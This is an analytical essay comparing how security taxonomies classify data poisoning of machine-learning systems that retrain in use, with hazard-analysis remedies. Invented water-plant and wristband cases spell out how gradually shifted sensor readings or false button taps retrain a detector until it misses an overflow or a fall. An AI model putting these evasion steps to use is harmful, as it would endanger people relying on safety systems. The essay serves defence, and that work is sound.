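Suppose a pump at a water plant fills a tank and stops when a sensor shows the target level, 38 cm below the rim. An anomaly detector compares the sensor's reading with a level calculated from the flow in and out. It learns the average gap between the two from the previous month's data and raises an alarm when the gap differs from that average by more than 5 cm. Sensors drift, so the operator refits the detector on the first of each month.

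An outsider who can alter the sensor's signal wants the tank to overflow. If the sensor reads 40 cm too low, the pump stops when the water is 40 cm too high. At the start of January the average gap is zero, so such a reading would set off the alarm. The attacker instead lowers the readings by 4 cm throughout January. On 1 February the detector learns that a 4 cm gap is normal, and in February it accepts 8 cm. By September the readings are 36 cm too low and the water stops 2 cm below the rim. After the refit on 1 October the detector accepts gaps of up to 41 cm, so the attacker lowers the reading by 40 cm and the tank overflows.

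NIST puts the false readings from January to September in the training stage, because in its own example of a plant, operators retrain a detector on "data collected during system operation" and the attacker imitates sensor signals "at training time". The reading that causes the overflow in October belongs to the deployment stage.

In ATLAS, the same attack falls under several of the attacker's aims. The targets of Initial Access include "an edge device such as a sensor platform". Physical Environment Access covers attackers who can reach "wherever the data is being collected", and Training Data Poisoning covers those who manipulate "data-collection processes". The October reading fits Defense Evasion, which means avoiding detection by "AI-enabled security software". Defense Evasion is closer to this attacker's aim than Persistence, although the poisoned data does leave a lasting foothold.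 None of these entries specifies a stage.

OWASP's documents classify the attack differently. In the AI Exchange, OWASP warns of poisoning when "training data is collected at runtime", but still files data poisoning as a "development-time threat". It explains that development includes preparing data and building models, often called "the training phase", so the label effectively means the training stage. In the *Machine Learning Security Top 10*, the attack fits Data Poisoning (ML02) and also Model Skewing (ML08), since the attacker changes the distribution of the training data. Neither entry specifies a stage.

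OWASP's lists for language models don't cover a water plant. LLM04:2025 defines data poisoning as manipulating "pre-training, fine-tuning, or embedding data", and the 2026 list is also for applications built on language models.

ENISA's 2021 report links poisoning to stages that include data collection, model training and monitoring, and the plant's attacker is active in all three. ENISA's 2020 report puts "window-based relearning", its term for retraining on recent data, under model maintenance, so the attack falls there.

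### The placements side by side

This table extends the comparison to other ways of updating a model. A cell gives a stage if the document's general definition fits the attack, even if the document doesn't name the updating method. For LLM04:2025, the system is a language model instead of a plant detector. "Both" means ENISA includes model training and the period when people use the product.

| Document | Scheduled retraining | Online learning | Federated updates |
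|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Training | Training | Training |
| MITRE ATLAS | No stage given | No stage given | No stage given |
| OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 | No stage given | No stage given | No stage given |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Training | Training | Training |
| OWASP LLM04:2025 | Training | Not covered | Not covered |
| ENISA, 2021 report | Both | Both | Both |

Apart from LLM04:2025, every row has the same entry in all three columns, so the label depends on which document an analyst uses and hardly at all on how the system learns. No label would change if the plant switched from monthly refits to updating the detector after every reading, even though the operator could no longer inspect a month's data before training on it.

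ENISA's row depends on the kind of poisoning. For false labels, such as the spammers' reports to Gmail, ENISA lists only stages before release. The plant's detector uses no labels, so that entry doesn't apply to it.

### Why the documents disagree

NIST classifies attacks by stage of learning, so its label refers to the nine refits from 1 February to 1 October, when the detector learns from the false readings. ENISA classifies them by stage of the product lifecycle, and the plant is in the monitoring phase for the whole ten months. They could therefore assign the attack to different stages even if they agreed on every date in the plant's records.

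MITRE sorts attacks by the attacker's aim. Its entries help an investigator understand why the attacker wanted access to the sensor and why the false readings grew so slowly, but they don't help establish when the operator refitted the detector.

The AI Exchange sorts attacks roughly by the part of the system that the attacker corrupts. The false readings are training data, so they belong under development even though they come from a running plant. OWASP doesn't apply this rule consistently, since its section on development-time poisoning also notes that attackers can alter a model directly "during runtime".

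NIST and OWASP's AI Exchange have the same entries in the table for different reasons, so they can classify other attacks differently even though they agree about the water plant. For example, if an attacker plants a false document in a database that a language model searches, the AI Exchange files the attack under development, like other data poisoning, while NIST treats it as an attack at inference time.

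### Do published mappings preserve the stage?

The OWASP AI Exchange has the broadest of these mappings. Its data poisoning entry links to matching entries in seven documents through OpenCRE, a catalogue that connects security standards. One of the seven is *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group. The table shows four of the links, along with other entries that an analyst of the water plant would need.

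| Document | Entry OWASP links to | Other relevant entries |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Targeted Poisoning | Availability Poisoning, which includes the example of a plant |
| MITRE ATLAS | Poison Training Data (T0020) | Physical Environment Access (T0041) |
| OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 | Data Poisoning (ML02) | Model Skewing (ML08) |
| Berryville risk analysis | Data Poisoning | Three entries on systems that learn in use |

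The links between these entries have no field for the lifecycle stage. They connect a "development-time threat" in the AI Exchange with a training-stage attack in NIST AI 100-2, an ATLAS technique with no stage, and an ENISA threat that spans most of the lifecycle. An analyst can reasonably conclude that the entries describe similar attacks, but not that the attacks happen at the same stage.

The link to NIST is useful but too narrow. It leads to the section on targeted poisoning, which changes a model's answers for a few chosen inputs. That category fits an attacker who wants one false reading to pass, arguably better than availability poisoning, where NIST puts its own plant example. But the linked section doesn't discuss retraining on operational data, so a reader who stopped there would miss the plant example and the cases of Tay, Gmail and VirusTotal.

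The mapping also needs regular updates. OWASP has added the August 2026 list for language models, but the mapping still uses the name "Poison Training Data", which MITRE replaced in July.

MITRE's own mappings lose more information. Many ATLAS entries link to ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional cyberattacks. The Persistence tactic has a counterpart there, but MITRE lists none for Training Data Poisoning. A security team translating the plant attack into ATT&CK could record the foothold but would have no direct equivalent for the poisoned readings. D3FEND connects attacks with defences through the digital objects they involve. It lists the poisoning technique under its old name, but MITRE has not yet assigned any objects to it.

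NIST AI 100-2 cites MITRE ATLAS's account of the VirusTotal case and discusses the incident as poisoning, which it defines as a training-stage attack. ATLAS does not assign its technique to a stage, so moving the case from ATLAS to NIST's scheme adds one.

NIST's identifiers also leave out the stage of an attack. Data poisoning is NISTAML.013, where "01" stands for an availability violation. Under integrity violations, the index lists evasion (NISTAML.022) next to backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023), although NIST classes evasion as a deployment-time attack and backdoor poisoning as a training-time attack. Anyone who builds a spreadsheet from these identifiers has to add the stage separately.

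Kravchik and colleagues describe in their abstract an attacker who fakes sensor signals "at training time" so that attacks go undetected "at test time". NIST's example of a plant uses nearly the same sentence but changes the second phrase to "at deployment time". Researchers commonly use "test time" to mean whenever a fitted model processes new data, but "deployment" is more ambiguous. A reader of NIST's version is more likely to assume that the training happened before the plant began using the detector.

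McGraw and colleagues compared their own taxonomy with the draft that NIST published in 2019. They classify attacks by how and where an attacker compromises a system, "and to some degree when". They match "how" with the attack consequences listed in NIST's draft, but they don't match "when" with anything.

### Sorting by influence on learning

In 2006, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues proposed a division that doesn't depend on whether the system has been released. An attack is causative if it influences what the system learns and exploratory if it doesn't. The water plant's false readings from January to September are causative because each month's readings change the next version of the detector. If the operator never retrained the detector, a false reading that slipped past it would be exploratory.

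This division works equally well for scheduled retraining, online learning and federated updates. It also shows whether the model and its training data need repair.

However, the division doesn't show when or how the false data got in, or how many refits have used it. In the invented case, the data arrives through a live sensor. If someone had instead tampered with the plant's archive before the operator installed the detector, the attack would also be causative, but the operator would need to check old files.

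An attack's classification can also change afterwards, as when spam later enters a filter's training data. If the operator includes October's data in the 1 November refit, the reading that made the tank overflow becomes a causative attack.

Later documents by OWASP and by McGraw and colleagues use "causative" more narrowly, as another name for data poisoning. A false federated update influences learning without false training data, so it is causative in the original sense but may not be in the narrower one. An analyst who treated the two terms as synonyms could leave out model poisoning.

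### The Berryville list

McGraw and colleagues, by contrast, list the manipulation of a system that learns in use as a separate risk. They identify 78 risks, of which 68 are grouped by nine components of a typical machine-learning system and ten concern the system as a whole. In their list of the ten most serious risks, they rank data poisoning second and "online system manipulation" third.

They call a system online if it keeps learning during operational use, and warn that an attacker can gradually retrain it through its ordinary input. The water plant fits this description well. Someone checking a live product against the list would find the attack without first deciding whether it belongs to training or deployment.

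The detailed entries also cross that boundary, listing online manipulation under datasets, the learning algorithm and the inference algorithm, which uses the fitted model to produce answers. For the inference algorithm, McGraw and colleagues recommend periodically resetting the system to a known state.

This could work at the water plant. Suppose the operator restores the original detector on 1 May, after three poisoned refits. By then the retrained detector accepts gaps of up to 17 cm, which is too little to make the tank overflow. The original detector would raise an alarm at April's gap of 16 cm, so the attacker would have to start again. But the operator retrains the detector to keep up with real drift in the sensor, and the reset would discard anything it had learned about that drift.

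A separate entry makes the risk easier to find, but it is unclear which systems the entry covers. McGraw and colleagues contrast online systems with offline ones, which engineers train once and then freeze. The plant's detector changes once a month and stays frozen in between. It fits their broad definition of an online system, but not their description of one as operating in "a continuous learning mode".

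Online manipulation also overlaps with data poisoning, which McGraw and colleagues define to include manipulating raw data before it goes into a training set. The plant attack therefore fits both entries, and an organisation counting incidents by category could count it twice. None of the three entries on online systems mentions false updates from participants in federated learning. Tay appears among the system-wide risks, under the public perception of machine learning, so even this list doesn't keep all the relevant material together.

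In a note on terminology, McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that runtime inputs and training data "may not be distinct" in an online system, which learns in use, and suggest telling the two kinds of attack apart by their effect. Input manipulation changes how the system treats that input, while data manipulation changes how it treats future inputs. The detector would have accepted January's reading anyway, so the reading matters for its effect on what the detector accepts later, which makes it data manipulation.

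The distinction works less well for test-time adaptation. In the attack Wu and colleagues tested, malicious images changed the model's answers for other people's images in the same batch. The affected images were neither the malicious input nor future inputs. Replacing "future inputs" with "other inputs" would cover this case, but the definition would no longer distinguish lasting changes from temporary ones.

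### ISO and ETSI

ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on threats to AI systems, might offer a better distinction, but there is little evidence either way. OWASP reports that the founder of the AI Exchange is working on the standard, so it could adopt the Exchange's division into development-time, input and runtime threats, though this is a guess based only on the shared contributor. The same person founded OpenCRE, so if the Exchange, the OpenCRE mapping and the standard agreed, they would not be three independent opinions.

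According to OWASP, other ISO standards don't yet cover federated learning or several defences against poisoning, including combining several models and adding clean training data. OWASP also says the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality doesn't include ways to detect malicious changes, which an operator would need for checking each month's sensor data.

OWASP links to a section called "Poisoning attacks" from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and separately recommends an ETSI report on the security of the data supply chain. These titles refer to a type of attack and a source of data, and neither suggests a separate category for systems that keep learning, although a title is weak evidence of what a document contains.

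## How can a stage label mislead a hazard analysis?

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm and the conditions that would lead to it. An analyst who reads "training-time attack" as "attack before release" may stop looking for poisoning once a product is in service, even if the product is still learning. The same misreading can also lead the analyst to misjudge who could attack, who should check the data, how long a test result stays valid and how many incidents to count. These errors are inferred from the wording of the labels and illustrated with invented cases, and it is unclear how often analysts make them in practice.

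### How safety engineers use timing

Safety engineers distinguish random failures, such as a relay wearing out, from systematic ones. *Systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, Electropedia, takes its definition from the safety standard IEC 61508. A systematic failure has a definite cause, and engineers can eliminate it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. A poisoned model fits this definition because it makes the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, and moving it to a new computer doesn't help.

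exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, published by a safety consultancy, explains that the standards committee left systematic failures out of its probability calculations. The committee thought that a change could fix them permanently. That is reasonable for a wiring error, which stays corrected once somebody has corrected the drawing. A model that keeps being retrained, however, can acquire the same kind of fault again from next month's data. The IEC definition allows for this because it includes operating procedures, but an engineer who is used to tracing systematic failures back to development may look only there.

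Designers also make assumptions that may stop being true after release. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of two aircraft that collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. The designers of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, assumed that pilots would follow it when its advice conflicted with an air traffic controller's, and that airlines would train them to do so. The airline involved had not provided that training for a long time. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking that it did, or whoever was responsible wasn't checking.

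Engineers also assign controls to phases and teams. One team might check the data before training, another test the finished model, and a third monitor the product in use. This works well as long as the phases follow one another, but retraining sends data from the last team back to the first.

### A hazard closed too early

Suppose an analyst looks up poisoning in a taxonomy and reasons as follows:

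1. Poisoning is a training-stage attack.
2. Training ended at release.
3. Nobody can poison the product any more, so the hazard is closed.

The premise that poisoning happens during training agrees with NIST AI 100-2. The premise that training ends before deployment is true of a model that its developer trained once and then froze, but false for a spam filter that is retrained every month on the previous month's mail. Attackers have a new opportunity to poison the filter each time it is retrained.

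The analyst might reply that "training" in premise 2 means the project phase that ended at release. Premise 2 is then true of the spam filter as well, but premise 1 is false if "training" has the same meaning there, because the spammers reported their own messages to Gmail as "not spam" long after release. The argument looks valid only because "training" means different things in premises 1 and 2.

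Even a frozen model can be at risk from poisoning. No new poisoned data can reach it, but it may already contain a backdoor that an attacker has yet to trigger.

### Working backwards from the harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, is less prone to this mistake because it starts from the harm. The analyst:

1. identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them;
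2. draws the system as a set of control loops, in which a controller acts on some process and receives feedback from it;
3. looks for control actions that would be unsafe to take, or to leave out, in a given situation;
4. works out why the controller might behave that way.

At the invented water plant, where false sensor readings slowly retrain an anomaly detector until a tank overflows, the hazard is water rising above the rim. The unsafe behaviour is that the detector raises no alarm when the sensor reads 40 cm too low. To explain it, the analyst examines the detector's "process model", which is how a controller represents the thing it controls. By October the detector classifies a 36 cm gap between the sensor reading and the calculated level as normal.

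Leveson and Thomas list several causes of unsafe control that apply here, including incorrect feedback to the controller and a decision rule that has become "inadequate over time due to changes or degradation". For security, they also ask how an adversary could introduce such a flaw or tamper with the feedback. An analyst can answer that question without knowing whether the plant is classed as in training or deployment. Treating a monthly refit as feedback that updates the detector's process model is an interpretation of the handbook's general categories, but a modest one.

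Older methods of hazard analysis often arrange events in a chain and may group them into stages, such as taxiing, take-off and cruising for an aircraft. Leveson and Thomas point out that analysing the parts separately works only if they aren't subject to feedback loops, but retraining on operational data is a feedback loop.

### An attacker with five wristbands

The label may also lead an analyst to assume that only an insider or a supplier could poison the data, because training sounds like something that happens inside a company.

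A hypothetical wristband detects falls among elderly people and phones a relative unless the wearer taps "I'm fine" within 30 seconds. Each month, the maker retrains the model on the previous month's alarms, counting an alarm as false if the wearer tapped and as a real fall otherwise. The wristband reacts to a type of movement only if at least half of the alarms for that type were counted as real. In a normal month, wearers set off 4,000 alarms, 100 of them by landing on something soft. Of those 100, 60 are real falls.

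A rival who wants the product to fail buys five wristbands, drops each one on a mattress ten times and taps "I'm fine" every time. Only 60 of the 150 alarms for soft landings are then real, or 40 percent. After the next refit, the wristband stops raising alarms for soft landings, so a wearer who collapses onto a sofa after a stroke gets no help.

An analyst thinking of insiders and suppliers would have listed the maker's data team and the company that sold it the original recordings. Screening staff and checking contracts would be sensible, but neither would stop a customer from misusing the button. The analyst would find the button more directly by asking Leveson and Thomas's question about tampering with feedback. They also warn that a feedback path on a diagram doesn't guarantee accurate feedback.

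The rival's 50 taps make up about 1.2 percent of the month's alarms but a third of those for soft landings. Vassilev and colleagues describe a similar technique, subpopulation poisoning, which targets one group of inputs. The attacker needs to know little about the model, and the number of poisoned examples required depends on the size of the group. An attacker can therefore do serious damage to a small group of users with very little data.

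The same harm could occur without an attacker. If 11 of the 60 people who really fell tapped "I'm fine" out of embarrassment, the share recorded as real falls would drop to 49 percent and the wristband would ignore soft landings. Vassilev and colleagues exclude failures without an adversary from their taxonomy, which is reasonable for a work on attacks, but a hazard analyst who uses their list has to add accidental failures.

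### Data checks that end at release

Before release, the wristband maker's data team asked nurses to compare 10,000 recorded movements with video. The team corrected the labels and marked "check training data" as complete in the project plan. After release, a product team took over the monthly refits. Nobody checks the taps, because both teams think the data team has already finished checking the training data.

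Vassilev and colleagues suggest that once developers have cleaned a data set, they can protect it with security measures that record its origin and reveal any tampering. For the wristband, these measures would show that the nurses' 10,000 recordings hadn't changed, but not whether this month's taps are honest.

The plan needs an entry to review before every refit. Leveson and Thomas recommend recording, for each important assumption, how and when somebody will check it and what to do if it is false. The maker could record the assumption that people tap only when they haven't fallen. Before each refit, staff could phone a sample of wearers and look for accounts with unusually many taps. The maker could postpone the refit if the wearers' answers don't match the labels.

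Leveson and Thomas advise that responsibility for the checking may need to lie outside the project, because managers under pressure tend to explain away bad news. The wristband's product team would be under such pressure. False alarms are a common complaint about these products, so a model that had stopped reacting to soft landings would look like an improvement.

### A test result that expires

In April, before release, the maker tested the wristband on 500 recorded falls. It detected 480, or 96 percent, including all 20 soft landings. The pass mark was 90 percent. If the rival's taps reach the model in July, the April result applies only to an earlier version that is no longer in use.

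Repeating the test is necessary but may not be enough. The poisoned model misses all 20 soft landings but still passes, because it detects 460 of the 500 falls, or 92 percent. The maker would notice the problem only by examining each type of fall separately, which would show that the score for soft landings had dropped from 20 out of 20 to zero.

Vassilev and colleagues describe methods of inspecting a predictive model for backdoors before deployment, when they note that developers usually validate and test it. One round of tests may be enough for a frozen model, but the wristband gets a new model each month, even though the name stays the same.

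Leveson and Thomas use "signposts" to mean events that should prompt a check on whether the original assumptions still hold. Their examples come from aviation, such as an increase in air traffic, but a refit would be a natural signpost for a system that keeps learning. Signposts are harder to define for online learning because there is no distinct new version. The operator would have to choose one, perhaps every 1,000 updates or whenever the model's answers to a fixed set of questions have changed by more than a certain amount.

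The assumptions behind a defence can also become false over time. Vassilev and colleagues cite an intrusion detector whose developers assumed that attackers would supply less than 2 percent of the data. No test before release can show that the share will stay that low. An overall limit may also be the wrong one to use, since the rival in the wristband case supplies less than 2 percent of the data and still succeeds.

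### One act, two incidents or none

In the invented example of the mail filter, 240 spam messages evaded the filter on 5 October and poisoned it on 1 November.

An organisation that lists deployment-stage and training-stage attacks separately might count these messages twice. The team that runs the mail service records an evasion in October, and the team that trains the filter records a poisoning in November. Managers then see two attacks and may conclude that they face two groups of attackers.

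The organisation might also fail to count them at all. The mail team could decide that some spam always gets through and close the case. The training team would look for signs of a break-in and find none, because the training program collected the messages as designed. This is the more serious error, because deleting 240 messages between 5 October and 1 November would still have prevented the poisoning, but neither team had a reason to do it.

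It would be better to record the act once and attach both effects to it, each with its own date. STPA already allows such links. Leveson and Thomas number every loss and hazard so that an analyst can link one hazard to several losses. An analyst could likewise link one batch of spam to both an unwanted delivery in October and a weaker filter in November.

### Fifty-two chances a year

An analyst who thinks of training as a single event will also underestimate the risk from repeated attempts. Suppose an attacker tries to poison a system at every weekly refit and has a 2 percent chance of success each time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 52 fail is

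0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35,

so the chance of at least one success in a year is about 65 percent.

| Refits in a year | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent |
| 12 | 22 percent |
| 52 | 65 percent |
| 365 | 99.9 percent |

An operator can't conclude from these figures that retraining less often would reduce the risk. A monthly refit uses about four times as much new data as a weekly one, so an attack's chance of success at each refit would probably be different.

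The assumption of independence is also doubtful, and the error can go in either direction. An attacker who examines each new version may learn from failed attempts. If the chance of success starts at 2 percent and rises by 0.1 percentage points each week, it reaches only 7.1 percent in the last week of the year, but the chance of at least one success during the year is about 91 percent.

On the other hand, the same defence may stop the same attack every time. Suppose one filter in ten has a weakness that gives the attacker a 20 percent chance of getting through each week, while the other nine are immune. For a filter chosen at random, the chance in any one week is still 2 percent. Over a year it is only about 10 percent, because the attacker almost certainly gets through the weak filter and never gets through the others.

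Gradual poisoning doesn't fit the calculation. At the water plant, each refit builds on the previous one, so the early refits have almost no chance of causing an overflow, but the ninth makes an overflow easy to cause.

The 2 percent figure would itself be hard to justify. Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers can calculate the probability of a chain of failures only if the failures are random, which human and software failures are not. An attacker chooses when to act and may give up or come back with a better method. The arithmetic is good evidence that the number of refits matters, but it is not a reliable way to predict what will happen to any particular system.

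### What the label gets right

NIST's label is still correct, as long as the analyst reads it as a stage of learning and finds out when the model updates. Vassilev and colleagues didn't design the taxonomy as a hazard analysis, and they explicitly make no recommendations about how much risk an organisation should accept.

The stage label also helps the wristband maker assign controls, because it points to the time before each refit, when staff can still remove the rival's taps. If a taxonomy called the same attack "deployment-time", the maker might concentrate on checking whether the wristband's motion readings were genuine. The readings were genuine, because somebody did drop the wristbands on a mattress. Only the labels attached to them were false, and those did no damage until the model learned from them.

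### Recent attempts to join security and hazard analysis

*Securing AI Systems* (2025) matches its own categories of attack, including data poisoning, with those in NIST AI 100-2 and ATLAS. It also identifies missing attacks, such as adversarial fine-tuning, which it finds in neither document. Its tables help an analyst translate the name of an attack, but the analyst still has to work out what harm the attack could cause in a given product.

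*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) adapts STPA to products with machine-learning components, working back from harms to safety requirements and then to the controllers that enforce them. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that developers of the most advanced models state which hazard analysis method they use. For companies without a method, it suggests a small trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat.

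*SAMD* (2026) comes closer to joining the two fields. It presents a tool for finding ways an attacker could feed false data to medical devices that use AI. The tool builds on STPA-Sec, a version of STPA that accounts for attackers, and lists possible attack paths by combining vulnerability databases, language models, research on attacks and medical knowledge. According to *SAMD*, existing approaches rely heavily on the user's knowledge of security. A tool like this could help the wristband's analyst, but a vulnerability database may not include a button that works as designed.

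A likely objection is that all this takes too much time and money for a system that changes every week. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* calls STPA labour-intensive and says that engineers mainly use it where lives are at stake, as in aviation. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA took much less time and money than traditional methods in comparisons, although Leveson developed it and isn't a neutral judge. Either way, nobody is going to repeat a full analysis every week. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends repeating the analysis after adding new safeguards and notes that much of the earlier work will often be reusable. For routine retraining, checking the assumptions that new data could have changed should usually be enough.

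### What to record beside the label

An analyst could avoid most of these errors by recording six more facts about each attack. The list of facts is a proposal, not a published standard, and draws on NIST's attacker capabilities, the handbook's questions about feedback and the five moments of a poisoning attack. The table applies the list to the water plant and wristband examples, both labeled "training stage" under NIST's scheme.

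| What to record | Water plant | Wristband |
|---|---|---|
| Entry route | The level sensor's signal, through the plant's log | The "I'm fine" button |
| Access needed | Control of the signal, and knowledge of the alarm limit and refit dates | Five wristbands from a shop |
| Update that uses the data | Nine monthly refits, from 1 February to 1 October, each using the previous month's readings | The next monthly refit |
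| Delay | Up to a month from a false reading to the refit; nine months from the first false reading to the overflow | Up to a month from the taps to the refit, then until a wearer has a soft fall |
| Trigger | The attacker lowers the reading by 40 cm in October | Any wearer's soft landing; the rival does nothing more |
| Does rollback remove the effect? | Only until the next refit, unless the operator also deletes the false readings and secures the sensor | Yes, unless the rival repeats the taps, because the next refit uses a new month's alarms |

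Recording the entry route and the access needed would have corrected the assumption about insiders. Naming the update and the delay shows that data checks have to be repeated. For spam that becomes training data, it also keeps both dates in one record. Recording the trigger shows whether the attacker has to act again, when a defender could still catch them.

Rollback needs the most care because its effect depends on which version the operator restores. After the overflow at the water plant, the operator could restore January's detector, which accepts gaps of no more than 5 cm. It would raise an alarm at once if the attacker were still lowering the readings by 40 cm. September's detector would be less useful because it had already learned to accept a gap of 32 cm as normal.

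Further training on clean data cannot always replace rollback. Vassilev and colleagues describe "latent" backdoors, which attackers design to survive retraining of a neural network's last few layers on clean data. An operator who relies on later retraining to remove the poison should test whether it has worked.

The plant's record also helps the operator choose controls. Because the attack depends on nine small steps, the operator could compare each new detector with the original and send a technician to inspect the sensor whenever the learned gap exceeds 10 cm. This would happen on 1 April, when the gap reaches 12 cm and the highest water so far has stopped 26 cm below the rim. The sensor might have drifted that far without an attack, but it would need recalibrating in that case too.

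The operator could also fit a float switch that cuts power to the pump when the water comes within 10 cm of the rim. The switch would work in July regardless of what the detector had learned by then. An analyst who starts from the overflowing tank would probably think of a float switch early on, but there is little reason for a security taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to mention one.
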